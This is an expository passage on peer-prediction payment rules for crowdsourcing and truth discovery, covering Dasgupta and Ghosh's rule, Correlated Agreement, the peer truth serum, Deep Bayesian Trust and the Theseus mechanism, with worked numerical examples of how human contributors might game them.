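Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first method that, without checking the answers, makes honest reporting a strict equilibrium, in which any contributor who deviates alone lowers their own expected payment. The platform treats each report as a forecast of what the reference contributor will say, and pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule rather than paying for a match.

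On the image-checking job, suppose the platform knows that 10 per cent of images are objectionable and that careful checkers are right 90 per cent of the time. If a checker sees something objectionable, Bayes's rule gives a 50 per cent chance that the image really is objectionable, and so a 50 per cent chance that the reference contributor will also say "objectionable". If the checker sees a clean image, the chance that the reference contributor will say "objectionable" is 11 per cent. The platform therefore treats a report of "objectionable" as a 50 per cent forecast that the reference contributor will say the same, and a report of "clean" as an 11 per cent forecast that the reference contributor will say "objectionable". It then scores the forecast against the reference contributor's actual answer.

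Under the squared scoring rule, a checker who saw something objectionable expects 75 per cent of the maximum payment for saying so and 60 per cent for saying "clean". A checker who saw a clean image expects 90 per cent for saying so and 75 per cent for saying "objectionable". Honest reporting has the higher expected payment in both cases, even though an honest report of "objectionable" matches the reference contributor's report only half the time.

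The conversion works only if the platform already knows how contributors' observations are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this requirement the method's main limitation. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that the platform can't assume any particular accuracy when contributors choose their own effort. The incentive for effort is also weak. When the reference contributors are careful, a checker who always says "clean" expects 84.7 per cent of the maximum payment, and a careful checker expects 87.5 per cent. The maximum has to be about $1.46 per image for that difference to cover 4 cents of effort.

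Peer prediction also has the default-answer problem. If everyone always says "clean", the 11 per cent forecast earns 99 per cent of the maximum. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with two contributors and a single yes/no task, any rule that asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

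Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each contributor for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, so the platform needs no prior knowledge. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that its guarantee of truthful reporting needs a very large number of reports on each task. A version for small groups avoids that requirement, but it pays contributors most when they all give the same default answer.

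### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule relies on contributors doing many similar tasks. Suppose Ann checks images 1 and 2, and Ben checks images 1 and 3. Ann gets one point if she and Ben agree on image 1. She loses one point if her answer on image 2 matches Ben's on image 3. Those are different images, so a match there reflects only how often they use each answer. If both always say "clean", Ann gains one point and loses one, so she scores zero.

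To calculate the expected score, let $r$ be the share of tasks whose true answer is "yes". Contributor $i$ says "yes" with probability $a_i$ when the truth is yes and $b_i$ when it is no. The difference $h_i = a_i - b_i$ is the contributor's *informativeness*. It is 0.8 for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of task, and zero for a guesser or for someone who always gives the same answer. If contributors $i$ and $j$ make their errors independently, the chance that both say "yes" on the same task is

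$$r\,a_i a_j + (1-r)\,b_i b_j$$

and the chance that both say "yes" on two different tasks is

$$\big(r\,a_i + (1-r)\,b_i\big)\big(r\,a_j + (1-r)\,b_j\big)$$

Multiplying out and subtracting leaves

$$r(1-r)(a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j) = r(1-r)\,h_i h_j$$

The same calculation for "no" gives the same result, so the expected score is

$$2r(1-r)\,h_i h_j$$

With $r = 0.5$ and both contributors right 90 per cent of the time, this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32. It equals the 82 per cent chance that their answers agree on the shared task minus the 50 per cent chance that they agree on different tasks. Contributors who guess or give a default answer have $h_i = 0$, so they have an expected score of zero whatever the reference contributor does. To cover 4 cents of effort, the platform has to pay 12.5 cents per point. This price rises to about 35 cents if only 10 per cent of the true answers are "yes",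 and to $3.16 if only 1 per cent are.

The rule can produce a negative score. When two careful contributors are paired, each gets +1 on 41 per cent of tasks and −1 on 9 per cent. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody owes the platform money. At 12.5 cents a point, a guesser then earns 12.5 cents on average and a careful contributor 16.5, compared with 9 cents under the bonus for checked answers.

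The platform must also balance how it assigns tasks. If Ann's answer on some image counted towards agreement but never towards the penalty, she would be paid for that image under plain output agreement and could profit from a default answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore count each answer equally often towards both. They also require that Ann can't single out tasks on which her reference contributors are likely to do worse, since she could put less effort into those. Under these conditions, full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, even when contributors differ in ability and can choose their effort separately for each task. If contributors also treat all their tasks alike, no other equilibrium pays them more.

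### When the reference contributors guess

The expected score is a product, so Ann's reward for being careful depends on how careful Ben is. The table shows what happens on the 4-cent task when Ann is careful but only some of her possible reference contributors are.

| Careful reference contributors | Ann's expected score | Price per point that covers 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 12.5 cents |
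| Half | 0.16 | 25 cents |
| One in ten | 0.032 | $1.25 |
| None | 0 | No price is enough |

For contributors who err equally often on both answers, informativeness is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is accuracy. Their average informativeness is therefore positive exactly when their average accuracy is above one half, which is the same reliability condition that truth discovery needs to get the labels the right way round. In truth discovery the condition applies to existing data, but here it applies to what contributors expect of each other before they start work. At 20 cents a point, care is worthwhile for Ann only if she expects more than 62.5 per cent of her possible reference contributors to be careful. If everyone expects less than that, everyone guesses, which makes the expectation correct.

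Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted contributors can rule out the equilibrium in which everybody guesses. These might be teaching assistants in a course or workers with long records of accuracy, and the payment rule doesn't need to identify them. Even a small chance of being compared with one gives careful work a positive expected score. But the proof assumes the platform can raise the price per point as far as necessary. If one reference contributor in twenty is trusted and the others guess, the platform must pay $2.50 a point on the 4-cent task. Once everyone is careful, each earns 80 cents for 4 cents' worth of effort.

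The label-swapping problem from the Dawid-Skene model also arises here. If both contributors reverse every answer, both values of $h$ are negative, so their product is the same as under honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and risky, since a contributor who reverses alone has a negative expected score. Liu and Chen (2018) rule it out on yes/no tasks by using the true share of each answer, but this method doesn't work if exactly half of the true answers are "yes".

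A more realistic danger is that contributors all rely on the same easy clue. Suppose half the images are dark, and contributors answer "yes" for those and "no" for the rest without judging what the images show. They always agree on the same image and agree half the time on different ones, so their expected score is 0.5 for almost no effort, compared with 0.32 for careful work. The derivation doesn't cover this case because their errors aren't independent. Shnayder and colleagues credit the general objection to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

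### Finding the right price

To set the price, the platform needs to know the cost of effort, which contributors may not reveal. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest running trials at rising prices and inferring the cost from the price at which accuracy improves. The platform can detect the improvement without knowing any true answers, because the scores measure how informative the answers are. On the 4-cent task, the average score is 0.32 if everyone is careful, 0.08 if half are (because both contributors are then careful in only a quarter of pairs), and zero if nobody is.

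The same price can lead to different results. Suppose careful work costs half the contributors 2 cents and the other half 6 cents, and the platform pays 20 cents a point. If everyone is careful, each contributor expects to earn 6.4 cents from careful work, which covers both costs. If only the low-cost half are careful, the expected earnings fall to 3.2 cents, which covers only the lower cost. If nobody is careful, careful work earns nothing, so all three situations are equilibria.

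A price of 18.75 cents would keep everyone careful if they were already careful, but the platform has to offer twice as much, 37.5 cents, to persuade the high-cost half while they are still guessing. A platform that sees an average score of 0.08 at 20 cents might therefore conclude that the price is too low, even though it is enough to sustain careful work. Trials that stop at 30 cents would find neither price.

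### More than two possible answers

When a question has three or more possible answers, counting exact matches can reward contributors for blurring distinctions between answers. Suppose a quarter of a set of pictures show apes, a quarter monkeys and half birds. Careful contributors always recognise a bird but confuse apes and monkeys one time in five. The table shows how much more often two careful contributors give each pair of answers on the same picture than on different pictures.

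| | Ape | Monkey | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | +0.1075 | +0.0175 | −0.125 |
| Monkey | +0.0175 | +0.1075 | −0.125 |
| Bird | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest contributors earn the sum of the three diagonal entries, 0.465. If both agree to say "ape" for every ape or monkey, they also earn the two entries of 0.0175, for a total of 0.5. So they earn more by giving the platform less information, and they no longer need to look closely.

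Shnayder and colleagues prove that the rule keeps its full guarantee if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the reference contributor, which means that every off-diagonal entry in the table is negative. The condition is plausible for "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" but not for grades, where one grader's 2 out of 5 for an essay makes a 3 from another grader more likely. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, they found that the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

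Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement rule, gives a point for any pair of answers with a positive entry in the table, so "ape" and "monkey" count as agreeing. As before, it subtracts a point if the answers to two different tasks would count as agreeing. Honest contributors now earn the sum of all the positive entries, the most that any strategy can earn. Someone who gives a default answer earns the sum of a full row or column, or a mixture of such sums, which is always zero. The platform needs to know only which entries are positive, and with many tasks it can estimate that from the reports.

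Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. No pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the task earns strictly less. On yes/no tasks, Dasgupta and Ghosh achieve a stronger property, in which honesty also earns strictly more than every other strategy that uses the task, except a shared relabelling of the answers. In the example, calling every monkey an ape earns 0.5 under Correlated Agreement, the same as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues treat effort as all or nothing, so the tie is harmless in their model. But if telling apes from monkeys takes extra work, a contributor who wants to save effort has no reason to do it.

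### The peer truth serum for crowdsourcing

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, handle several answers by paying more for matches on rare ones. For each contributor, the platform counts how often each answer occurs among everyone else's reports on a batch of similar tasks. Let $R(x)$ be the share of answer $x$. A contributor who reports $x$ gets $1/R(x) - 1$ points if a reference contributor on the same task also reports $x$, and loses one point otherwise. If the chance of a match is $P$, the expected score is

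$$\frac{P}{R(x)} - 1$$

A contributor who reports $x$ without looking at the task matches the reference contributor with probability $R(x)$, so the expected score is zero for every answer. In the paper's example, 40 reports on ten tasks are 50 per cent $a$, 30 per cent $b$, and 10 per cent each $c$ and $d$. A contributor who works out that the answer is $a$ expects the reference contributor to agree with probability 0.75, which gives an expected score of 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5 points. The expected score would be −0.67 for reporting $b$ instead, zero for $c$ and −0.5 for $d$.

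An earlier version of the serum used answer shares fixed in advance, so contributors could all report the rarest answer and earn a large bonus. In the crowdsourcing version, the shares are calculated from the reports, so if everyone reports $d$, $R(d)$ is 1 and the score is zero. The paper also covers the case where contributors report $a$ for both $a$ and $d$, and $b$ for both $b$ and $c$. Someone who found $a$ then matches more often, with probability 0.8, but $a$ now makes up 60 per cent of all reports, so the score falls to 0.33.

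On the ape and monkey pictures, this rule does reward the finer distinction. A contributor who honestly reports an ape matches a careful reference contributor 68 per cent of the time, and "ape" makes up a quarter of the reports, so the expected score is 1.72. If everyone says "ape" for both animals, every report matches, but the score is only 1.

The rule assumes that when a contributor finds an answer, their estimate of its frequency rises by a larger factor than their estimate for any other answer. Someone who measures 26 degrees may also expect more reports of 25 or 27, as long as 26 gains the most relative to its usual frequency. Contributors must also be unable to tell the tasks apart except by their answers. Otherwise they could coordinate on some other feature, as with the dark images.

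Radanovic and colleagues argue that a small share of honest contributors is enough to create the right incentives. In their example, 10 per cent are honest and the rest answer at random, choosing $a$ 30 per cent of the time. The expected score for honestly answering $a$ stays positive but falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so the platform has to pay more than six times as much per point to cover the same effort. The paper includes a way to elicit a price at which careful, honest work is the most profitable equilibrium. If every reference contributor guesses, the score is zero, as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

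### Spreading trust from a few known answers

Under these rules, Ann's pay depends on how careful Ben is. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) removes this dependence by estimating how informative Ben is and correcting for it. The platform gives a small group of contributors gold questions mixed with new tasks, and estimates each contributor's accuracy from the gold questions. It then gives a second group some of the same new tasks, along with others. It estimates the second group's error rates by comparing the two groups' answers on the shared tasks and accounting for the first group's error rates. It then uses the second group's answers to assess a third group, and so on.

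The formula for the expected score shows why this is possible on yes/no tasks. The platform observes the agreement in excess of chance, which is $2r(1-r)h_i h_j$. If it knows $r$ and the reference contributor's $h_j$, it can divide the excess by $2r(1-r)h_j$ to get the contributor's informativeness, $h_i$. With $r = 0.5$ and a reference contributor who is right 90 per cent of the time, $h_j$ is 0.8, so an excess of 0.32 implies that $h_i$ is 0.32 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.8. If the reference contributor is right only 70 per cent of the time, $h_j$ is 0.4 and the same contributor produces an excess of 0.16, which again gives 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8. For tasks with more than two answers, the platform solves a set of linear equations for the contributor's whole Dawid-Skene error table.

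The payment is proportional to the sum of the contributor's accuracies on each possible answer, minus one. On yes/no tasks, this quantity is $h_i$. Effort on a batch of 50 of the 4-cent tasks costs $2, so the platform has to pay $2.50 per unit of informativeness. A careful contributor then averages $2 and a guesser averages nothing, whether or not the others are careful. Goel and Faltings prove that careful, honest work is a dominant strategy for anyone whose observations are positively related to the truth, provided that each contributor uses the same strategy throughout a batch.

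The Deep Bayesian Trust paper also argues that its method is fairer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a careful contributor expects half as much payment when paired with someone whose accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.9. In the hierarchy of de Alfaro and colleagues, contributors at lower levels know that their assessors are less accurate. With Deep Bayesian Trust, a contributor's expected payment depends only on their own answers.

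The proof assumes that each pair shares a very large number of tasks. With 30 shared tasks and a reference contributor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the estimate of a careful contributor's informativeness has a typical error of about 0.18. If the reference contributor is right 55 per cent of the time, the typical error is about 1.8, more than twice the quantity being estimated. Goel and Faltings exclude reference contributors whose answers carry no information, but weakly informative ones also make pay close to random. In their simulations, successive groups of 5, 25, 125 and 625 contributors chose at random among honest answers, guesses and reversed answers. Average pay was positive for honest contributors, about zero for guessers and negative for reversers. Thirty gold questions, given only to the first five contributors, were enough to start the chain.

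If every contributor guesses, the platform never finds informative answers to pass on and has to give everyone gold questions. But this isn't an equilibrium, because a careful contributor would still earn $2 for the batch. The known answers therefore replace the careful reference contributors in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The method still relies on contributors making errors independently. If Ann and Ben tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than the model predicts, and the platform overestimates Ann's accuracy.

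### How many tasks a rule needs

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only two answers from each contributor, but it assumes that careful people are right more than half the time. Without any assumption about how observations are related, a rule that rewards honesty needs more tasks, and two papers from 2026 calculate how many. Both papers require that contributors never gain by distorting their answers, whatever the others do, and that unrelated answers earn nothing on average.

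Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, show that for yes/no tasks no such rule exists with three or fewer shared tasks, except one whose average payment is always zero. With four or five, there is essentially one rule, which Kong had proposed earlier, and from six tasks on there are others. The reason lies in the quantity

$$D = r(1-r)\,h_i h_j$$

which is half of Dasgupta and Ghosh's expected score. $D$ can be negative, when one contributor's answers tend to be the reverse of the other's. In that case a contributor could raise the payment from a negative amount to zero by answering at random. A rule that never rewards such distortion has to pay according to $D^2$ or something built from it. $D$ itself is the expected value of a score that uses two tasks, and squaring it takes four.

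With four tasks, the best version of this rule pays zero unless both contributors say "yes" exactly twice. If they do, each gets 8/3 points for agreeing on all four tasks or on none, and loses 4/3 points for agreeing on two. Two careful contributors with $r = 0.5$ average 0.41 points each, so each point must be worth 39 cents to cover 16 cents of effort on the four tasks. They get zero about 80 per cent of the time.

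This guarantee covers honesty but not effort. If the reference contributor guesses, $D$ is zero, so honest reporting is no worse than any other strategy but earns nothing. If half the reference contributors guess, the price doubles to 78 cents, as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

The platform can stop early if the first three tasks all produce the same pair of answers, because the payment will then be zero whatever happens on the fourth. Aznag and colleagues also describe a different rule that needs only three tasks on average, but in some cases it pays more the longer the questioning lasts. A contributor who notices this can keep avoiding the answer that would end the questioning.

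*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to $n$ possible answers, for which $2n$ tasks are necessary and sufficient. A five-star rating therefore needs ten tasks. With three or more possible answers, rules of this kind can also fail to reward useful answers. If contributors recognise birds perfectly but can't tell apes from monkeys at all, their expected payment is zero. And if one contributor gives five-star ratings while the other says only "good" or "bad", no rule that meets the requirements can give the five-star contributor a positive expected payment.

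### Paying for agreement on rankings

In some tasks, people rank items such as conference papers, student essays or a chatbot's possible answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that needs no penalty term. For each pair of items, a contributor gains one point if a reference contributor puts the two in the same order and loses one if not. With four items there are six pairs, so the score runs from −6 to 6.

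Plain agreement works better for rankings because, before anyone looks at the items, the two possible orders of a pair are equally likely. On yes/no questions, an honest but unusual answer can be less likely to match than a false one. In a ranking, a contributor who thinks essay A is better than essay B has reason to expect that others are more likely to agree than disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in several standard models of how people rank things, even when the contributor knows much more about the essays than the ranking reveals.

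If the other contributors are honest, an honest ranking also has at least as good a chance as any other ranking of reaching any given score. This matters when contributors dislike risk or need a minimum score to be rehired. The guarantee covers contributors who rank different subsets of the items, if the platform scores each person against one randomly drawn reference contributor. Adding up scores against several reference contributors can make honest contributors more likely to receive the lowest payment.

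Contributors can still use a default answer, because they all score the full 6 points if they submit the items in the order the platform listed them. Chen and colleagues prevent this by shuffling and relabeling the items separately for each contributor. The listed orders then agree on half the pairs on average, and copying them earns nothing. Among strategies that don't depend on the labels, everyone ranking honestly earns the most, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings.

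Shuffling doesn't hide features of the items themselves. If annotators all rank chatbot answers by length, they agree on all six pairs and score 6 points, whereas careful annotators who agree on 82 per cent of pairs average 3.84. Chen and colleagues suggest also rephrasing the answers for each annotator, which could disguise their length, but a platform can't rephrase an essay without changing what the contributors are supposed to judge.

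## Theseus, a payment rule designed for truth discovery

Most of the payment rules described so far are for labels, but truth discovery often combines numbers, such as noise levels measured by people's phones. Theseus is a payment rule for numerical readings that runs alongside a truth discovery algorithm. Jin and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and extended it to yes/no tasks in 2019. Theseus scores each contributor against a randomly chosen reference contributor. In Jin and colleagues' model, the reward for careful measurement stays the same even if the reference contributor is careless.

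### The payment formula

Contributors see the payment formula before they decide whether to join and how carefully to measure, and the platform pays them before it runs truth discovery. To keep the mathematics simple, Jin and colleagues assume that every contributor does every task. They also assume that each contributor works equally hard on all tasks, because the algorithm gives each contributor only one weight.

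The payment doesn't use the weights or the estimated truths, so the platform can pair Theseus with CRH or any other method that uses the same two-step loop. For each contributor $s$, the platform picks another participant $r$ at random and compares their readings on all $M$ tasks:

$$p_s = b - a \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_{sm} - x_{rm})^2$$

The platform sets $a$ and $b$ in advance. The most anyone can earn is $b$, and $a$ is the amount deducted per unit of mean squared difference between readings. Suppose $b$ is 15.85 cents and $a$ is 5 cents per squared decibel. If Ann and Ben measure the noise on three streets and their readings differ by 1, 0 and 1 decibels, the mean squared difference is 0.67 and each earns 12.5 cents.

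### The best level of effort

Contributor $s$ in this model chooses the standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of their errors, within personal limits. The effort costs $c_2 - c_1\sigma_s$. If $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 10, measuring with a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels costs 9.5 cents, and measuring with 5 decibels costs 5 cents.

Let $e_s$ and $e_r$ be the errors of the contributor and the reference contributor on one task. The truth cancels when we subtract one reading from the other, so

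$$(x_s - x_r)^2 = e_s^2 - 2e_s e_r + e_r^2$$

The first and last terms average $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$. The middle term averages zero because the errors are independent and centred on zero. The contributor's expected utility is therefore

$$U_s = b - a(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2) - (c_2 - c_1\sigma_s)$$

The reference contributor's standard deviation appears only in a separate deduction, $a\sigma_r^2$. It lowers what the contributor earns by the same amount at every level of effort, so it has no effect on how much effort is best. As $\sigma_s$ grows, utility changes at the rate $c_1 - 2a\sigma_s$, which is positive below $c_1/(2a)$ and negative above it. The best choice is therefore $c_1/(2a)$, or the contributor's minimum if they can't get that low:

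$$\sigma_s^* = \max\Big\{\frac{c_1}{2a},\ \sigma_s^{\min}\Big\}$$

To get full effort from everyone, the platform has to set $a$ high enough that $c_1/(2a)$ is no higher than the smallest standard deviation anyone can reach. If that is 0.1 decibels and $c_1$ is 1, $a$ must be at least 5.

Suppose the lowest standard deviation Ann can achieve is 0.5 decibels. If $a$ is 5, letting it rise to 2 would lower her expected payment by 5 × (4 − 0.25), or 18.75 cents, and save her 1.5 cents of effort, so she keeps it at 0.5. If the platform sets $a$ at 0.25, $c_1/(2a)$ is 2. The same change lowers her expected payment by only 0.94 cents and saves her 1.5 cents of effort, so she lets her standard deviation rise to 2.

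Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for yes/no tasks, contributors earned nothing for care if all the reference contributors guessed, because a guess carries no information. Theseus avoids this problem because its model assumes that even careless readings are centred on the truth. A precise reading is therefore closer on average to a careless reference reading than an imprecise one is.

The most precise contributors determine how large $a$ has to be for everyone. If one person could reach 0.01 decibels, $a$ would have to be 50, and every disagreement would cost ten times as much. A platform might prefer to set $a$ at 1, in which case contributors who could do better than 0.5 decibels would work only hard enough to reach 0.5, and the rest would still make their full effort.

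### Who joins

The reference contributor's precision does affect whether joining is worthwhile. Jin and colleagues therefore choose $b$ so that only people whose minimum standard deviation is at or below a threshold $\Delta$ want to take part. Let $V$ be the average squared standard deviation of the people below the threshold, who will serve as each other's reference contributors. The platform sets

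$$b = a(\Delta^2 + V) - c_1\Delta + c_2$$

Substituting this into the expected utility cancels $V$ and $c_2$. A contributor who makes full effort, with minimum $\sigma$, expects

$$U = (\Delta - \sigma)\big(a(\Delta + \sigma) - c_1\big)$$

If $a$ is large enough to get full effort from everyone, the second bracket is positive, so the sign of the utility depends on the first bracket, which is positive for people below the threshold and negative for people above it.

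Suppose the threshold is 1 decibel and people's minimum standard deviations are spread evenly between 0.1 and 4. The squares of the minimums between 0.1 and 1 average 0.37, so with $a$ at 5, $b$ is 5 × 1.37 − 1 + 10, or 15.85 cents. Ann, whose minimum is 0.5, expects a payment of 12.75 cents for effort that costs 9.5, which leaves her 3.25. Someone with a minimum of 1.2 expects a payment of 6.80 cents for effort that costs 8.80, so they stay out to avoid losing 2 cents. Making less effort wouldn't help them, because their payment would fall by more than their cost would.

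Game theorists call a rule *individually rational* if nobody expects to lose by following it. Theseus has this property because anyone who would lose on average stays out, but it doesn't protect people from bad luck. Ann's average payment is 14.55 cents if her reference contributor has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 9.60 cents, barely more than her costs, if the standard deviation is 1.

The threshold determines the quality of the data and the total payment. The table shows both for 130 potential contributors with the costs above. The last column gives the typical error of a plain average of the readings from those who join.

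| Threshold | Expected number who join | $b$ in cents | Average payment | Expected total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 10.37 | 9.93 | 66 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 30 | 15.85 | 12.15 | 365 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 63 | 35.02 | 20.98 | 1,329 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 130 | 113.35 | 58.65 | 7,625 | 0.21 |

Raising the threshold makes the plain average less accurate, because the extra contributors are less precise. Truth discovery gives them less weight, but even with ideal weights, admitting all 130 contributors instead of the best 30 would only cut the typical error from 0.058 to 0.055. The total payment would be 21 times as large, mostly because everyone would receive the higher $b$, including people who would have joined for much less.

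If the threshold is very low, nobody may join. Jin and colleagues give the lowest threshold at which at least one person joins with a chosen probability. For 130 people and a probability of 90 per cent, it is about 0.17. But the payment rule needs at least two participants, because each must have a reference contributor. At this threshold, nobody joins 10 per cent of the time and exactly one person joins 23 per cent of the time, so the platform can't apply the rule in a third of cases.

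*Budget feasibility* means that the expected total payment is within the platform's budget. Jin and colleagues guarantee it with a condition that is cautious because it covers the case in which everyone joins and measures as precisely as the best contributor. In the example with a threshold of 1, the condition requires a budget of 2,048 cents, while the expected total payment is 365 cents.

The calculations so far assume that the platform knows everyone's costs. If it knows only a range for $c_1$ and $c_2$, it sets $a$ for the highest possible $c_1$ and uses two thresholds. Suppose $c_1$ is between 0.8 and 1, and $c_2$ is between 9 and 11. With $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 17.6 cents, people with a minimum below 0.97 join whatever their costs, and people with a minimum above 1.2 stay out. Those in between join only if their costs are low enough.

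### The simulations

Jin and colleagues tested Theseus on simulated contributors, with CRH as the truth discovery algorithm. True values were spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each contributor's minimum standard deviation was between 0.1 and 4, and their maximum between 5 and 10. One set of simulations had 30 tasks and 120 to 150 contributors, and another had 130 contributors and 10 to 40 tasks. For each combination, they generated data and ran CRH 10,000 times.

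Jin and colleagues compared Theseus with two baselines. In one, all contributors make as little effort as possible, as they would under flat pay. In the other, each contributor picks a standard deviation at random between their minimum and maximum. Theseus gave much smaller average errors than both, whether or not the platform knew contributors' exact costs. The paper plots the errors but doesn't tabulate them. By a rough calculation, if all 130 contributors make the least effort, a plain average of their readings has a typical error of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the 30 who join at a threshold of 1.

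Jin and colleagues assigned the simulated contributors the effort that the theory predicts under Theseus, and less effort under the baselines, rather than letting them choose. The simulations therefore confirm that more precise readings give better estimates, but they don't test whether the payment rule would make people more precise.

It is also unclear which thresholds the simulations used. Jin and colleagues drew them at random between the lower limit described above and an upper limit, which is meant to keep the sum of the participants' standard deviations below five times the best contributor's standard deviation. With their settings and 130 contributors, the formula for the upper limit gives about −0.08. A standard deviation can't be negative, so no threshold lies between the two limits.

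In the journal version, Jin and colleagues also plot the average error against the probability that nobody joins. Lowering the threshold reduces the error but makes it more likely that the platform gets no data.

### An error bound that grows with the crowd

The upper limit on the threshold comes from the way Jin and colleagues measure accuracy. They prove that the probability of an average error of at least $\alpha$ is no more than

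$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sum_s \sigma_s}{\alpha}$$

and they design Theseus to keep this bound low. But the sum grows with every contributor who joins. With one contributor whose standard deviation is 0.5, the bound on the probability of an average error of 1 or more is 0.40. With two it is 0.80, and with three it is 1.20, which is no information at all, since probabilities never exceed 1. Averaging three independent readings would actually reduce the typical error from 0.5 to 0.29, and in the simulations the error fell as the number of contributors rose.

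The bound is loose because Jin and colleagues bound the error of a weighted average by the sum of all the individual errors, although it can't exceed the largest one. Taken literally, their goal of minimising this sum would lead a platform to recruit only its best contributor. The result about effort doesn't depend on the bound, so a platform could keep the payment formula and choose the threshold by another method, such as comparing costs and errors as in the table above.

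### Yes/no tasks

The journal version applies the same formula to yes/no tasks, such as reporting whether a stretch of road has potholes. Jin and colleagues describe this as categorical data, but their analysis covers only two possible answers. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the squared difference is 1 when two contributors disagree and 0 when they agree. The rule then becomes output agreement, with a payment of $b$ minus $a$ times the share of tasks on which the two disagree.

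Instead of a standard deviation, each contributor chooses a probability of error, $\epsilon_s$. Two contributors disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$\epsilon_s(1-\epsilon_r) + \epsilon_r(1-\epsilon_s) = \epsilon_r + \epsilon_s(1 - 2\epsilon_r)$$

The reference contributor's error rate now multiplies the contributor's own. If the reference contributor guesses, $\epsilon_r$ is 0.5, so the last term disappears and the contributor earns nothing extra for taking care. This problem, which also occurs under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, arises because errors on a yes/no task aren't centred on zero. When the truth is "yes", anyone who errs must say "no", so two errors on the same task always go in the same direction.

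Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's error rate is at most some limit $\bar\epsilon$ below one half. With an effort cost of $c_2 - c_1\epsilon_s^2$, full effort is then best if

$$a \ge \frac{2c_1\bar\epsilon}{1 - 2\bar\epsilon}$$

For $c_1 = 1$, the price per disagreement must be at least 1.5 if the limit is 0.3, 4 if it is 0.4 and 49 if it is 0.49. The yes/no version of Theseus therefore relies on the assumption that contributors are better than chance, and the price rises steeply as that assumption weakens.

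The model also assumes that a contributor is equally likely to err whichever answer is true, which rules out default answers. If contributors can give default answers, Theseus has the same weakness as output agreement in the image-checking job, where always saying "clean" paid as well as looking at the image. The simulations don't include default answers. They compare Theseus with cases where contributors have their highest possible error rates or random ones, and errors are again much lower under Theseus.

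### Invented readings

In the model, contributors choose how carefully to measure and then report what they measured, so they can't invent readings. If they could, everyone might report 65 decibels for every street. All the differences would be zero, and each person would earn the full 15.85 cents with no effort, compared with the average of 2.70 cents that participants keep under honest measurement. This is the numerical version of the uninformative equilibrium. It would also mislead the truth discovery algorithm, which would find perfect agreement.

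A few people who invent readings can drive out honest contributors. Suppose true noise levels are spread evenly between 60 and 70 decibels, and some participants always report 65. Their reports then have a mean squared error of 8.33, so Ann loses more than 40 cents on average when she is compared with one of them. If they make up more than about 8 per cent of the crowd, she expects to lose money by joining. However, people who invent readings also lose heavily when they are compared with honest contributors. They profit from joining only if about 64 per cent of participants do the same, so they would have to coordinate.

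Contributors may also adjust honest readings without any coordination. Suppose a street's noise level is usually about 60 decibels, with a standard deviation of 5 from day to day, and Ann's readings also have a standard deviation of 5. If she reads 70, her best guess for the true level is 65, halfway between the usual level and her reading. An honest reference contributor would report 65 on average, so she does best by reporting 65 too. But if the reference contributor makes the same adjustment, she should expect a report of about 62.5 and report that instead. If everyone reasons this way, the reports end up at 60 whatever the phones measure.

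This matters much less when readings are precise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels, Ann's best guess after a reading of 70 is 69.9, and the adjustment would earn her a tiny fraction of a cent. So by keeping out imprecise contributors, the threshold also limits the temptation to adjust readings. The problem is greatest when errors are about as large as the usual variation in what people measure.

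### Shared errors

The derivation of the best effort assumes independent errors centred on zero, but one of the Theseus paper's own examples, leaving a phone in a pocket to save effort, probably breaks this assumption. *Pay as How Well You Do* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2015) reports an experiment in which ten people measured the noise in a meeting room with tablets. A device in a pocket gave readings at least 5 decibels lower than one outside, so the pocket pushes the readings in one direction.

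Suppose keeping the phone in a pocket causes an error of exactly 5 decibels. The error cancels out when two pocket users are compared, but it adds 25 to the squared difference when a pocket user is compared with someone who holds the phone correctly. At 5 cents per squared decibel, each of them loses 125 cents. If nearly everyone holds the phone correctly, using a pocket is therefore a very expensive way to save effort. If more than half of the participants use their pockets, those who hold the phone correctly lose more on average than pocket users, so the payments favour the wrong behaviour. Truth discovery also depends on most participants reporting accurately.

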